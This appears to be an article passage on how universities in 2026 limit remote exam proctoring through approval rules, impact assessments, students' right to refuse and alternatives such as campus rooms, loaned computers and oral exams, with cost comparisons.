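On 14 May, Normandale Community College told instructors that its Honorlock service would end on 19 May (*Discontinuation of Honorlock*, 2026). It recommended Respondus instead, so proctoring could continue with another vendor. The college also advised instructors who still needed a recording to download the full session and store it securely online, so leaving a vendor can create new copies of students' videos.

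The testing bodies ACCA and LSAC made the clearest moves away from remote exams in 2026. Recent university restrictions mostly concern who may approve proctoring and what happens to a student who refuses it.

### Approval before use

Approval rules can stop an instructor from adopting intrusive software on impulse. UW-Green Bay requires instructors to ask at least twelve weeks before the semester about any tool that isn't already approved. Using an unauthorised tool can lead to discipline and may invalidate the assessment, which would harm students who did nothing wrong.

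A draft directive from Ontario Tech University would require a privacy impact assessment before anyone uses a proctoring system in an exam. The university would publish a list of authorised systems and use the same security settings in every course, so an instructor couldn't add a room scan for just one course.

Ordinary privacy assessments may miss whether the software works equally well for everyone. According to Linkletter's *Remote Proctoring Through an Ethical Lens*, the British Columbia Institute of Technology also requires an algorithmic impact assessment before its educational technology committee can approve a proctoring system. The assessment must examine bias and automated decisions and include the institution's plan for reducing the risks. Linkletter is vice-chair of that committee and a strong critic of proctoring. Proctorio sued Linkletter over links to its videos, and they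 settled in November 2025.

Brock University's senate approved an ethical framework for educational technology in May 2025. According to Linkletter, the framework uses a proctoring tool that disproportionately flags darker-skinned students as an example of what not to buy. This is a sensible test, but to apply it, a university needs a tool's error rates for students with different skin tones.

An assessment takes staff time and doesn't stop any data collection by itself. The assessment helps if the university is willing to switch features off or reject the product. It also needs repeating, as the Australian National University found.

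A University of Hawaii (2024) memo on distance courses moved the decision about proctoring from individual instructors to programmes. A programme that requires paid proctoring must cover the cost or get the regents' approval for a fee. Having to find the money gives the programme a reason to consider whether it needs proctoring.

### A right to say no

Consent means more when the university offers an alternative to students who refuse. Valdosta State University's *Remote Proctoring Policy and Faculty Guidelines and Best Practices*, approved in 2024, follows guidance from the University System of Georgia. In the first week of term, students fill in a form to choose either remote proctoring or an on-site test. The syllabus must describe the process, and students may not watch another student's room scan, something that had happened at Cleveland State.

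The Georgia guidance also tells universities to stop recording students in their homes "to the extent possible". Valdosta still provides Respondus Monitor, which will usually record students at home. Its testing office has limited space, so the university could struggle to honour the right to refuse if many students used it.

Under *Guidance on Remote Proctoring* (Thiel, 2025), public universities in Montana must offer an alternative to any student who is unwilling or unable to use electronic proctoring. The student doesn't have to prove a disability or explain the objection. One suggested alternative is for an approved person to supervise the exam at an agreed place, which could suit someone who lives far from campus. Students have to pay for electronic proctoring, and if they pay directly, the university must tell them about the charge when they register, while they can still pick another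 course.

Minnesota State, a system of public colleges and universities, lists a supervised in-person session, an unrecorded live video call, a paper and an oral exam as possible alternatives. The Ontario commissioner gave McMaster similar advice.

### What the alternatives remove and what they cost

These alternatives protect students from different things:

| Measure | Data collection it removes | What remains | Main cost |
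|---|---|---|---|
| Campus room with university computers or paper | Video of the home, software on the student's machine | Ordinary ID check and supervision | Rooms, staff and students' travel |
| Loaned computer | Access to private files, programs and the student's own device identifiers | Camera and microphone at home | Buying, preparing and delivering computers |
| Live person on an unrecorded video call | Recordings, automated flags and face templates | A person sees the room | Staff time, and no video for an appeal |
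| Help with removing the software | Possible collection after the exam | Everything already sent to the vendor | A reminder and some technical support |
| Project, paper or oral exam | Most or all exam monitoring | The work itself, or a short conversation | Marking time, and AI help with written work |

A campus room removes the most surveillance while keeping a conventional exam. It does little for online students in another state, or for the participant with the hour-long bus journey, unless the university can find a room near them. Offering both a campus room and an exam at home costs more than offering one, but it accommodates students who value their privacy and those who value staying at home.

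Loaned computers address only the problem of installing proctoring software on students' own devices. In their first study, Balash and colleagues recommended that universities limit standalone proctoring software to university-issued devices. Hutchinson and colleagues suggest letting people rent computers with the software already installed. Renting would be a poor solution for students who can't afford it, since they would have to pay to keep a vendor's software off their own laptops.

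A human proctor on a video call avoids automated errors. Concerns about fairness led the vendor ProctorU to prefer human proctors, and eCampus News' *ProctorU ends use of software-driven online proctoring* (2021) reports that the company stopped offering proctoring by software alone. But an ordinary group call has its own privacy problems. Rutgers warns that noise from one student's home can reach everyone else if microphones are on, that a proctor in a large exam may have to keep switching between screens, and that these platforms have no reliable controls on how recordings are stored and deleted.

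The cost may be less of an obstacle than universities assume. If one person can watch 25 students, a two-hour exam for 200 students takes 16 hours of staff time, or $480 at $30 an hour. At Ohio University's price, Proctorio would cost those students $600 in total, and someone would still have to review the flags. However, the university would pay the $480 itself.

Helping students remove proctoring software is the easiest measure to adopt. In the 2020 survey, 32 of the 36 students who had installed standalone software said they had uninstalled it, but only 31 of the 65 with a browser extension said they had removed or disabled it. Students may forget an extension because it has no window of its own. Hutchinson and colleagues propose reminders after the exam, or extensions that delete themselves after a set time.

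Redesigning the assessment can make proctoring unnecessary. Of the surveyed George Washington University instructors who didn't use proctoring, 34 replaced exams with work such as projects and papers, and 14 made their exams open-book. Burgess and colleagues recommend redesigning assessments above any other measure. But the survey and the recommendation both predate ChatGPT, which has made take-home work a weaker alternative.

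Oral exams are harder to cheat on because the examiner can ask follow-up questions. At 15 minutes each, 200 students would take 50 hours, about three times as long as watching them all on a video call. An instructor could instead set a project and question each student about it for five minutes, which would take about 17 hours. Some students find speaking much harder than writing, so they would need another option.
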